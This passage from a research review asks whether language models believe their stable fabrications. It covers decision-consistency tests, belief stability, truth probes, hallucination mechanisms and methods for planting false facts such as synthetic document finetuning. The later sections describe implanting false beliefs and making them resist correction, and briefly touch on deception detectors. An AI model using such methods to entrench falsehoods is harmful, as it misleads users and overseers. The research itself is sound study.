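Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's answers and decisions about the same uncertain question are consistent. They used three domains with 500 cases each, and gave each model 16 prompts about every case. In the first domain, the model judged from survey data whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it judged from the transcript of a Werewolf game whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

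Three of the prompts asked how likely the event was. One asked for a number, one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these simply asked what to do, such as whether to screen the patient. The rest stated a probability threshold, offered a bet, or specified how much worse a missed case would be than a false alarm.

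These prompts came in matching sets. Suppose a bet wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth taking when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 0.2. The same threshold applies to screening if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

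Without further restrictions, success would mean little, because one number can encode anything. The digits of 0.0110100111010010, for example, could simply list sixteen yes-or-no answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore required the relationship to be monotone, so that a higher z can only make the model more likely to act as if the event is true. For a yes-or-no decision, they used

probability of yes = σ(α + β · ln(z / (1 − z))), with β > 0

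where σ is the sigmoid function that linear probes also use, and α and β are constants fitted for each prompt. If β is 3 and α is 4.16, a model offered the 4-to-1 bet accepts it 98 percent of the time at z = 0.5, half the time at z = 0.2 and 8 percent of the time at z = 0.1.

For the most capable of the nine models, predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values, and guessing again gives 0.5. Predictions were much worse for less capable models. These models also often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This inconsistency was largely absent in the strongest model. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not noticeably improve the predictions.

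By the interpretationist standard, this is good evidence that capable models have degrees of belief about these cases. But the experiment tested judgements under uncertainty, not fabrications. Every prompt contained the evidence, such as the patient's profile, so a model could have worked out each answer from scratch, and its answers would agree because the evidence was the same each time. A question about Clara Venn contains almost no evidence, so the model's answers would have to draw on something it has stored.

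Much of the research on stable errors uses small models, and a small model's decisions may not fit even its true answers. If so, we would learn little about its fabrications from finding that its decisions don't fit them either.

Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest a simpler test. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive value of all the other answers combined. Researchers could therefore ask such a model how likely it is that Venn died in 1871 and check whether its decisions fit that number. For weaker models, a stated probability was much less predictive.

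### How a belief holds up alongside other beliefs

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) looked at whether a model still supports a claim when it considers the claim together with other things it accepts. They trained a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither from the model's hidden state. They count a statement classified as true as a belief, one classified as false as a disbelief, and one classified as neither as suspended judgement.

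The graded stability of a belief P is the share of non-disbelieved statements x for which the probability of P given x stays above a threshold t:

stability(P) = (number of x with Pr(P given x) > t) / (number of x)

Here x covers every other statement in the test set that the model believes or suspends judgement on. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gives to any of the model's beliefs. A second probe estimates Pr(P given x) from the hidden state for a sentence of the form "Given x, P."

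As a toy case, let P be "Clara Venn died in 1871", with a probability of 0.90 on its own, and let t be 0.5. Suppose there are four other statements that the model does not disbelieve.

| Statement x | Pr(P given x) | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Clara Venn died in Lisbon | 0.95 | Yes |
| Clara Venn studied ferns | 0.90 | Yes |
| Paris is in France | 0.90 | Yes |
| Clara Venn spoke at a congress in Vienna in 1875 | 0.20 | No |

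The stability of P is 3/4. If the model rejected the statement about the congress, that row would drop out and the stability would be 3/3, or 1. A low score can therefore show that a model hasn't rejected statements that conflict with its claim, as we would expect if it had learned the claim as an isolated association.

In practice, the scores probably reflect how easily irrelevant text disturbs the probe's reading more than they reflect conflicts between the model's beliefs. Dies and colleagues used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words, and combined each belief with roughly 1,000 to 1,600 others from the same subject. Almost none of these have any bearing on P. Learning that Surat is in India, for example, gives you no reason to change your mind about whether Oslo is in Norway. Many of the statements are also about invented things, such as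 a city called Norminsk. An ideal reasoner would score close to 1, but the typical model averaged 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words.

The stability measure still adds information beyond confidence. The probability of P alone typically explained less than half of the variation in stability. After Dies and colleagues took that probability into account, different models still tended to agree on which beliefs were unusually stable. This agreement could reflect a real property of those beliefs, or just a feature of the statements or the probing method that affects every model similarly.

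They also tested whether stability predicts how a model responds when challenged. They paired beliefs that had almost the same probability but different stability, asked the model whether each was true or false, and then expressed mild doubt three times. They measured movement as the average amount by which the probability of the model's first answer changed after each challenge. For example, if that probability goes from 0.95 to 0.80, then 0.85, then 0.75, the changes are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, so the movement is 0.10.

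There were 36 settings, one for each combination of 12 models and three subjects. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 settings, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. The typical difference was only one to three percentage points. Because the settings share statements and some of the models are related, 30 out of 36 is weaker evidence than it would be if the settings were independent.

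A judgement's stability is not a sign that it is true. Dies and colleagues warn that a wrong judgement that resisted all counterevidence would be highly stable but unreliable.

Dies and colleagues use the probe's output to determine what the model believes, so a false statement can count as a belief. They do not report separate results for false beliefs. There may be few of these, because they trained the probe on statements labelled by their actual truth, and an accurate probe would classify most false statements as false. Comparing false and true beliefs of equal probability would test the belief account more directly.

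### Confident answers that collapse

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that studied "delusions") used 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Before each question, the researchers inserted a conversation in which several other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it named Jacob Palis after the other agents did.

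The model may have believed its answers despite this collapse. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gave opposing advice more than twice the weight it deserved, and Qwen3 may do the same. The size of the collapse also seems to depend on the set-up. In a later test with unanimous wrong answers, the same model was still 62 percent accurate on one group of consistently answered questions and 81 percent accurate on another.

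What separated those two groups was how well the model answered related questions. For each of 2,000 facts, Xu and colleagues prepared about eight "neighbour" questions. Some asked about an attribute of the right answer and some about a consequence of it. Others were multiple-choice questions that the model could answer only by telling the right answer apart from similar ones. The neighbour-consistency score combines the results:

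score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is how often the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to p_m are the same for the m neighbours. If a model always gets the original question right, and gets three neighbours right 100, 90 and 10 percent of the time, its score is the cube root of 0.09, or about 0.45. An ordinary average would be 0.67, so one neighbour that the model usually gets wrong lowers the score a lot.

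The researchers then compared the facts with scores in the top and bottom 35 percent, using only questions the model had initially answered correctly every time. The table shows how much accuracy the models lost when the prompt included misleading remarks from other agents or misleading text attributed to a source such as a blog or an academic paper.

| Model | Other agents, high score | Other agents, low score | Sources, high score | Sources, low score |
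|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

Facts with low scores lost 1.5 to 2 times as much accuracy as facts with high scores. Repetition alone would not have revealed this difference, because the model had repeated all of these answers in every sample.

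Popularity could explain part of the difference. Another model rated the facts' popularity out of ten, and the median was about 7 for the high-scoring facts and about 4 for the low-scoring ones. The high-scoring facts were also easier. A model has probably read a popular fact more often, which could make it hold that fact more firmly and do better on the neighbouring facts, even if it never connects the fact with its neighbours.

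A correct answer can work like an isolated association. In one example, a model always answered Belfast when asked where in Waldo County, Maine, the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began, but it answered no when asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County. The railroad's name contains the answer, so the model could have taken it from there without any information about the town. After the model was given text stating that Burnham Junction was in Waldo County, it changed its answer to Burnham Junction.

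A wrong answer to a related question does not always show a gap of this kind. One model always named Queen Emma as a co-founder of the Queen's Medical Center in Honolulu, but answered no when asked whether "Emma" is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. The question left out her title, so the model may not have connected the name to Queen Emma.

Xu and colleagues also produced fragile knowledge on purpose. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B mostly got wrong and trained it on 10,000 paraphrased questions and answers about them. Its accuracy rose from 4.8 to 92.4 percent, but fell to an average of 30.9 percent when misleading context came first. Training the model to give the same answer after many different passages, some about related facts, raised that average to 60.6 percent. So a model can learn to answer many wordings of a question and still get it wrong when the context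 is misleading. Xu and colleagues caution that someone could use the second training method to make false information harder to correct.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how well a model's other judgements fit its stable fabrications. The neighbour-consistency score cannot measure this in its present form, because it counts only correct answers. A false claim always scores zero, however well the model's other answers fit it.

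A simple fix is to count an answer as fitting if it follows from the model's claim, whether or not the answer is true. For Clara Venn, "not alive in 1880" would count as fitting. Researchers would then subtract the rate at which the model gives the same answer about similar people for whom it makes no such claim.

As with the other tests, researchers would compare the fabrications with plain guesses and with true answers of about the same probability. Each fabrication and its matching true answer should also be of the same type, such as dates of death, and concern equally well-known subjects. Otherwise, a difference in fit could just reflect the effect of popularity that Xu and colleagues found.

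Researchers would have to write most of the follow-up questions themselves, but they could draw some from the model's own reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) includes a prompt for having a fact-checking model pick out three false statements that were central to how a model reached or justified its answer. Researchers could ask about those statements in new conversations to see whether the model accepts them or wrote them only to support that answer.

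Researchers could use Smolin and Wilder's method to test whether a model's decisions about a fabrication fit its stated confidence. For each claim, separate prompts would ask the model how likely the claim is, offer it bets on the claim, or ask it to act on the claim. For an invented software package, the model could choose between a short script that installs the package and a longer one that works without it, with different consequences if the installation fails. Researchers would fit the constants α and β on true answers and guesses, then use them to predict decisions about fabrications. This is a realistic test because, in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate in domains not used for fitting. If a model gave an invented package a 90 percent chance of existing but refused bets that it accepts for real packages at 90 percent, its stated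 confidence in the invented package would mean something different from its stated confidence in a fact.

For graded stability, researchers would replace the thousand unrelated facts with a smaller set of statements that bear on each claim, such as one about the congress in Vienna. A fabrication about a real person may conflict with true things the model has learned about them. If the model accepts both, the fabrication has not displaced the knowledge that contradicts it, which we would expect a belief to do.

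If the belief account is right, the fabrications should fit the model's other judgements about as well as the matched true answers do, even when a question does not repeat the original cue. Researchers should publish a score for each claim, because an average could be misleading. If fabrications fit half as well as true answers on average, every fabrication may be loosely connected to the model's other judgements, or half may be beliefs and the other half isolated associations.

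## What linear probes find inside the model

A model's answers can be consistent with a false claim without showing how the model represents that claim. With an open model, researchers can train a probe on statements whose truth nobody disputes, then apply it to the model's stable fabrications. If the model believes its fabrications, they should score about as high as known facts, provided the probe detects truth rather than something correlated with it.

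### The early claim

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published "The internal state of an LLM knows when it's lying". According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they had two models of about 7 billion parameters read true and false statements, and trained a small neural network (not a linear probe) to tell from the hidden states which statements were true. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the network was 71 percent accurate, compared with 53 percent for showing the model five examples and asking it whether the sentence was true. The paper's title overstates the result, because the models only read prepared statements and asserted nothing themselves.

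Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the hidden states for true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Their simplest probe takes the average hidden state for each group and uses the difference as its weights:

w = (average h for true statements) − (average h for false statements)

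They also tested whether the model uses these hidden states. They asked LLaMA-2-13B whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, then replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding one from a prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada. Replacing a state at the end of the sentence made the model more likely to answer "TRUE". At least for simple facts, then, the model's answer depends on information collected at the end of the sentence.

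*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a very small model to demonstrate one way a text predictor can learn to separate true statements from false ones. In the training data, true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones, so telling them apart helps the model predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual associations and only much later learned to separate true from false. If large models learn in a similar way, they could represent a misconception as true when it mostly appears in otherwise accurate text.

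### What a truth probe may respond to instead

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann soon found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe could be detecting "close association", such as the link between "Beijing" and "China". Association matches truth in sentences like "Beijing is in China", but not in "Beijing is not in China", which is false even though the two names are just as closely linked. The probability a model assigns to the text has the same problem. For LLaMA-2-70B, it correlated with truth at 0.85 on statements about the locations of cities, but at −0.63 on the negated versions.

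This confusion depends partly on which layer of the model the probe is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on other such statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they labelled nearly all the true ones false and the false ones true. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain statements worked on both kinds.

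The probes also did worse when a statement required computation. For arithmetic, and for claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names, the probes could read truth only in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for factual recall. Many stable fabrications, such as an invented date of death, involve factual recall, so a probe should work on them, but only if it comes from a suitable layer and passes the negation test. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the direction that the probe found.

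These experiments probe the model while it reads a statement that somebody else wrote. Studies of error detection usually probe the hidden state from which the model produces its own answer, or the state at the end of that answer. A model might process "Clara Venn died in 1871" differently when it reads the sentence in a document than when it completes the sentence itself, so a probe trained in one setting may not work in the other.

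### When the probe and the answer disagree

If a model makes a false claim and a probe marks it as false, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows better. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In their example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe gives a probability of 0.9 that "yes" is incorrect. They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

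- In "deception", the probe is confidently right while the model's answer is confidently wrong. (They use the word for consistency with earlier research and do not claim that the model intends to deceive.)
- In "confabulation", the model gives a confident wrong answer, but the probe is unsure. This is yet another meaning of that word.
- In "heterogeneity", the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

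Most disagreements were of the last two kinds. The probes were more accurate overall largely because they were better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1 percent accurate and the probe was 88.6 percent accurate. A weighted average of the two was 90.5 percent accurate, so the model's answers contained some information that the probe had missed.

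Confident contradictions were common only on CREAK, a crowdsourced set of true and false statements. But both models were only about 50 to 51 percent accurate on it, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the result. Their probes also had an advantage, because the probes learned from many labelled examples and the models had none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on such examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets of questions.

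If a well-tested probe confidently classified a stable fabrication as false, that would be evidence against the view that the model believes it. An uncertain result would suggest that the model has no settled view, however often it repeats the claim. A confident "true" is harder to interpret, because the probe may be detecting the strength of the model's associations rather than belief.

### False answers produced in the same way as correct ones

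Cheang and colleagues give the best evidence for this last possibility. They build on findings by Mor Geva and colleagues about how models recall facts. In the early layers, the model adds stored information to the hidden states for the subject's name. In the middle layers, attention, the mechanism that lets one position in the text draw on others, carries some of this information to the last position. The upper layers then extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues asked whether models produce false answers by the same process.

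They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is", along with similar ones about mothers, spouses and birth dates. They then blocked attention to the person's name and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before (P) and after (Q), using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ_i P_i ln(P_i / M_i) + ½ Σ_i Q_i ln(Q_i / M_i), where M = (P + Q) / 2

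The result is 0 if blocking changes nothing and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap at all.

Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association can help a model complete true sentences about him, but it can also lead the model to produce the false claim that he was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu. Suppose the model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" at a probability of 0.8, which falls to 0.1 when it is blocked from attending to his name. If we group all other answers together, the divergence is about 0.28. Now suppose the model completes the same sentence about the little-known Brenda Johnston with "Portland" at a probability of 0.12 before blocking and 0.10 after. The divergence is about 0.0005, so her name had almost no influence on the answer.

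Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for correct answers as the threshold. They called a wrong answer above the threshold an associated hallucination and one below it an unassociated hallucination. If the average were 0.2, "Chicago" would be associated and "Portland" unassociated. The table shows their results for LLaMA-3-8B.

| | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
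|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share of answers about the least popular people | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most popular people | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Similarity of last-position hidden states within the group, layer 25 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |

The last row compares the directions of hidden states for different prompts, where 1 means the same direction. Unassociated hallucinations have similar hidden states because those states contain little about the particular person. The hidden states for correct answers and associated hallucinations vary with the person, and the two groups largely overlap.

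Associated hallucinations resemble correct answers partly because Cheang and colleagues selected them for depending strongly on the subject's name, as correct answers do. However, corrupting the hidden states of the name or of the last position also affected the two groups similarly, and the labels did not depend on either test.

### What detectors can and can't separate

Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to tell correct answers from each kind of hallucination separately. They also tested simpler signals that do not use hidden states. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

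| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every signal detected unassociated hallucinations well, but answer probability and popularity were no better than chance on associated ones. The selection method may partly explain the result for answer probability. Blocking attention usually has a large effect only if the model had concentrated its probability on a few answers, so the threshold tends to select confident errors.

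An associated hallucination is not necessarily a stable fabrication, because Cheang and colleagues took one greedy answer per prompt and did not require it to recur. The last row of the table, which comes from five samples per prompt at temperature 0.7, gives some idea of the overlap. As with semantic entropy, the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.5 if every associated hallucination had recurred in all five samples. For it to reach 0.62, at least about 24 percent of them must have varied across samples.

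The rest may have been stable under resampling, but nobody tested them with reworded prompts. A fabrication can also be stable without being associated in this sense. Cheang and colleagues tested base models, so their data don't include guesses that became fixed during post-training.

### Represented as true, or only recalled

One explanation for the overlap is that the model represents its associated hallucinations as true, just as it does its correct answers. Cheang and colleagues prefer the explanation that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored information, regardless of whether that information is true. Both explanations predict weak separation, so observing it doesn't show which is right.

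Negation could help here too. If a model always says that Obama was born in Chicago, researchers could have it read three sentences and apply a truth probe to each.

| Sentence | The probe responds to association | The probe responds to truth, and the model believes the claim | The probe responds to truth, and the model does not believe the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in Chicago | High | High | Low |
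| Obama was not born in Chicago | High | Low | High |
| Obama was born in Honolulu | High | Low | High |

The last column assumes the model has stored the right answer. If it has stored no answer about his birthplace, all three scores should be close to the middle. The test would be most convincing if the probe already handled negation on known facts, and if changing the hidden state for the first sentence also changed the model's answers about his birthplace.

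Without such results, the recall explanation has somewhat better support. It explains why unassociated hallucinations are easy to detect, since the model recalls little about those people. It also explains why associated hallucinations are more common among popular people, about whom the model has more to recall. Associated hallucinations made up 29 percent of all errors in the most popular group and about 1 percent in the least popular. But recall doesn't rule out belief, because a model also recalls the facts it has right, and a false claim it had learned as a fact would look like recall too.

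### The information that remains

The best probe separated associated hallucinations from correct answers better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.69 (95 percent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). The hidden states therefore contain some information that distinguishes the two, but not enough for reliable detection. At a threshold of 0.5, one detector flagged 60 percent of the associated hallucinations and 32 percent of the correct answers.

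The information a probe detects also doesn't have to be about truth. If 60 percent of the associated hallucinations were about spouses, compared with 40 percent of the correct answers, a probe that detected only whether a question was about a spouse would score 0.60.

Tan and colleagues' probes did better on self-consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same question set. The two results are compatible if self-consistent errors are a mixture of unassociated and associated errors. For example, if 60 percent were unassociated and 40 percent associated, a detector that scores 0.93 on the former and 0.69 on the latter would score about 0.83 overall (0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.69). The models, questions and probes differed, so this shows only that the figures don't conflict. Such a mixture would mean that many self-consistent errors are repeated guesses about subjects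 the model knows little about, and that the better candidates for belief are among the errors that probes miss.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found another sign of doubt using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many separate signals, most of them inactive at any given time. In Gemma 2B, one signal just before the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same signal is active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that police have not disclosed someone's condition. So the model sometimes represents something like "unknown" and answers anyway. They did not test recurring errors separately, and the signal may be much weaker for those.

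### Recognising the name without knowing the fact

Ferrando and colleagues also found signals that indicate whether the model recognises a name. In Gemma 2, some signals are active almost only for known basketball players, films, cities and songs, and others are active almost only for unknown ones. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activates the first kind, and the invented "Turquoise Submarine" activates the second. The researchers counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

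These signals affect whether the model answers. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal led it to invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. The "unknown" signal also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that extract facts, which is the same route that Cheang and colleagues blocked. (These interventions were large, about twice the size of the hidden state itself, so the signals may have less influence in normal use.)

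Such a signal can misfire because it responds to the name rather than the particular fact. By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to say that it can't answer, and signals for familiar names suppress this tendency. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several signals for familiar names were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer.

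This would help explain how some stable fabrications start. The model recognises the subject, so it doesn't decline to answer, and a strong association supplies the answer. Both the recognition and the association are stored in the network, so the same answer can return in every new conversation. But the model can recognise Karpathy's name without believing that he wrote the paper, so this mechanism fits the association account at least as well as the belief account.

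When the subject is invented, the model's hidden states look less like recall. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) compared Llama 3 8B's hidden states on prompts about real and invented entities. A classifier trained only on prompts about celebrities was 91.5 to 99 percent accurate on the seven other kinds of prompt, including those about proteins and airports. One trained only on medical prompts was 50 to 58 percent accurate on the other kinds, little better than chance. The unmodified model listed headaches and numbness when asked for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which does not exist. After Ardoin and colleagues shifted its hidden states towards those for real entities, it replied that there was no such disorder.

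That result is surprising if the shift just makes the invented disorder seem familiar, since this should make the model more likely to describe it. The direction may have more to do with whether the model retrieves stored information or makes something up. In a control test, a classifier trained on questions that need no knowledge, such as what the last letter of "Marie Curie" is, did little better than chance on the main prompts. This also suggests that the direction doesn't just mark familiar names.

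### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

A probe that can only output "true" or "false" cannot show that the model has stored nothing about a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore tested a three-way probe like the one behind the graded stability measure. They trained its third label, "neither", on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and used 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two-way probes often confidently classified such statements as true or false, even with a calibration step that let them give no label.

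The three-valued probe computes a separate score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities, much as a model does with tokens. If a fabrication scores 1 for "true", −1 for "false" and 2 for "neither", the probabilities are 0.26, 0.04 and 0.71. Without the "neither" option, "true" would get 0.88, and the fabrication would look like a firm belief.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites, so a statement can score low on "true" without scoring high on "false". Moving hidden states along the "true" direction changed the probability of the correct word more than that of a random word, which is some evidence that models use this information.

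A three-valued probe could help test the three accounts. If the probe classifies a stable fabrication as "neither", the model probably has no settled view of it, and repetition would reflect a strong guess or an association. If the probe classifies stable fabrications as "true" as often as matched facts, that would support the belief account. However, the "neither" training examples all contain made-up names, so the probe may learn to recognise strange names instead of missing knowledge. It would then miss a fabrication about a real person with a familiar name. Real but obscure facts that the model demonstrably lacks would make better training examples.

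### When invented names unsettle other judgements

Unfamiliar names can also affect how a model judges facts it normally accepts. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in 21 models in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Before asking a model whether a true statement was correct, they gave it 100 statements about places, drugs or words that don't exist. Some used names from well-known fiction, such as the city of Bikini Bottom, and others used newly invented names, such as Norminsk. They then measured how many true statements the model had accepted before but no longer called true.

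| Subject | After newly invented names | After names from fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 51–53% | 17–27% |
| Meanings of words | 49–67% | 29–34% |

These are medians across models, and each range covers two sets of inserted statements. The pattern was less clear for drugs. The statements that models dropped were often ambiguous or obscure, such as one about Lima, Ohio, which is easy to confuse with the capital of Peru.

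The corresponding changes in probe readings were much smaller, at under 8 percent in every subject. For the probe test, Dies and colleagues left the models unchanged and retrained the probe with the invented statements labelled as true. The small changes show that the retrained probe could classify those statements as true without rejecting many more real facts. They do not show that the models kept their beliefs while their answers changed. Testing that would have required probing the hidden states while the models read the inserted text.

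The study measured only true statements, so it can't show whether fabrications are more fragile. But if a model dropped half of its stable fabrications after reading such text, that would be similar to what happens with its facts about cities.

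## False facts planted on purpose

A model's fabrications are hard to compare with the facts it gets right, because the two usually differ in popularity and confidence as well as in truth. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by planting a false fact. They know where the claim came from and how much text supports it, and they can vary its plausibility and test the same model before and after planting it. If the model learns the claim from text that asserts it, the result also gives some idea of what a false belief would look like on the other tests.

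Planting a false claim in a model doesn't show whether the model believes it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that checking for a planted belief requires much the same methods as checking for any other, and that the model's answers could still come from role-play or sensitivity to context.

### Three ways to plant a claim

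The most complete study of this kind is *Believe It or Not*, by Stewart Slocum and colleagues. They planted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and sorted them into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Example | Conflict with what the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None |
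| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | With reports of the event, but not with basic knowledge |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | With technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | With basic science |

Another of their claims was that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background and consequences. A bare claim leaves too much open. For example, stating only that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't settle whether a year is still the same length.

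They then compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts, which are instructions that the model reads before the conversation, to make the claim as convincing as possible. The researchers used the most effective one.
- **Weight editing.** The program AlphaEdit changes the model's weights so that a subject leads to a new object, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" to 450°F. The researchers split each description into single-sentence claims and edited them in.
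- **Synthetic document finetuning.** A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that take the claim for granted. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text.

The synthetic documents totaled about 20 million tokens per claim. The web pages, together with a marker at the start of each synthetic document, made the model less likely to mention the claim in unrelated conversations.

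Weight editing comes closest to planting a bare association, because it ties one phrase to another. Prompting means asking the model to go along with a claim it may not accept. Document finetuning teaches the model the claim roughly the way it learns ordinary facts.

### Whether the model uses the claim

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the models requests that did not mention the false claim but whose answers should depend on it. For the cake, they asked for practical work, such as code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. They also asked about consequences, such as the heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs, and for rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run because heat affects how long they last. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out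 ambiguous answers.

Prompted and document-trained models usually answered in line with the planted claim, except when it was egregious. Edited models mostly didn't, and editing often implanted only one aspect of a claim.

One planted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the prompted model and the document-trained model both answered yes and cited the invented research. The edited model discussed both sides without mentioning that research.

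Some effects of document training extended to other topics and languages. Training on a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but the models' answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean also fitted the claims. A link between particular English words would not explain this, although a link between concepts might.

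The results for recent events are less impressive than they look. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false versions these events had not happened. A model whose training data ended before the events would expect that anyway, and the model often answered in line with the false version even without being trained on it.

The variety of the documents mattered a great deal. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions but worse on consequences and estimates. Xu and colleagues likewise found that answers trained in through paraphrases were fragile.

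### Pressure, evidence and longer reasoning

The researchers also challenged the planted claims in three ways. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim was true. Finally, they had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns.

Document-trained models mostly kept their claims, except for some egregious ones, while prompted models often gave theirs up. For example, one planted claim was that Kansas voters narrowly passed an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, though they actually rejected it. After the warning about false training, the document-trained model repeated the invented result, but the prompted model gave the real one. The prompted model evidently still had the right answer available while it was asserting the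 false one.

Holding a position through the debates is weaker evidence of belief than it sounds. In the published debate with the document-trained model about Kansas, the opponent mostly argued that such a narrow win could hardly have changed the law immediately, and did not say that the amendment had failed. Someone who believed the amendment had passed would have little reason to yield to that argument.

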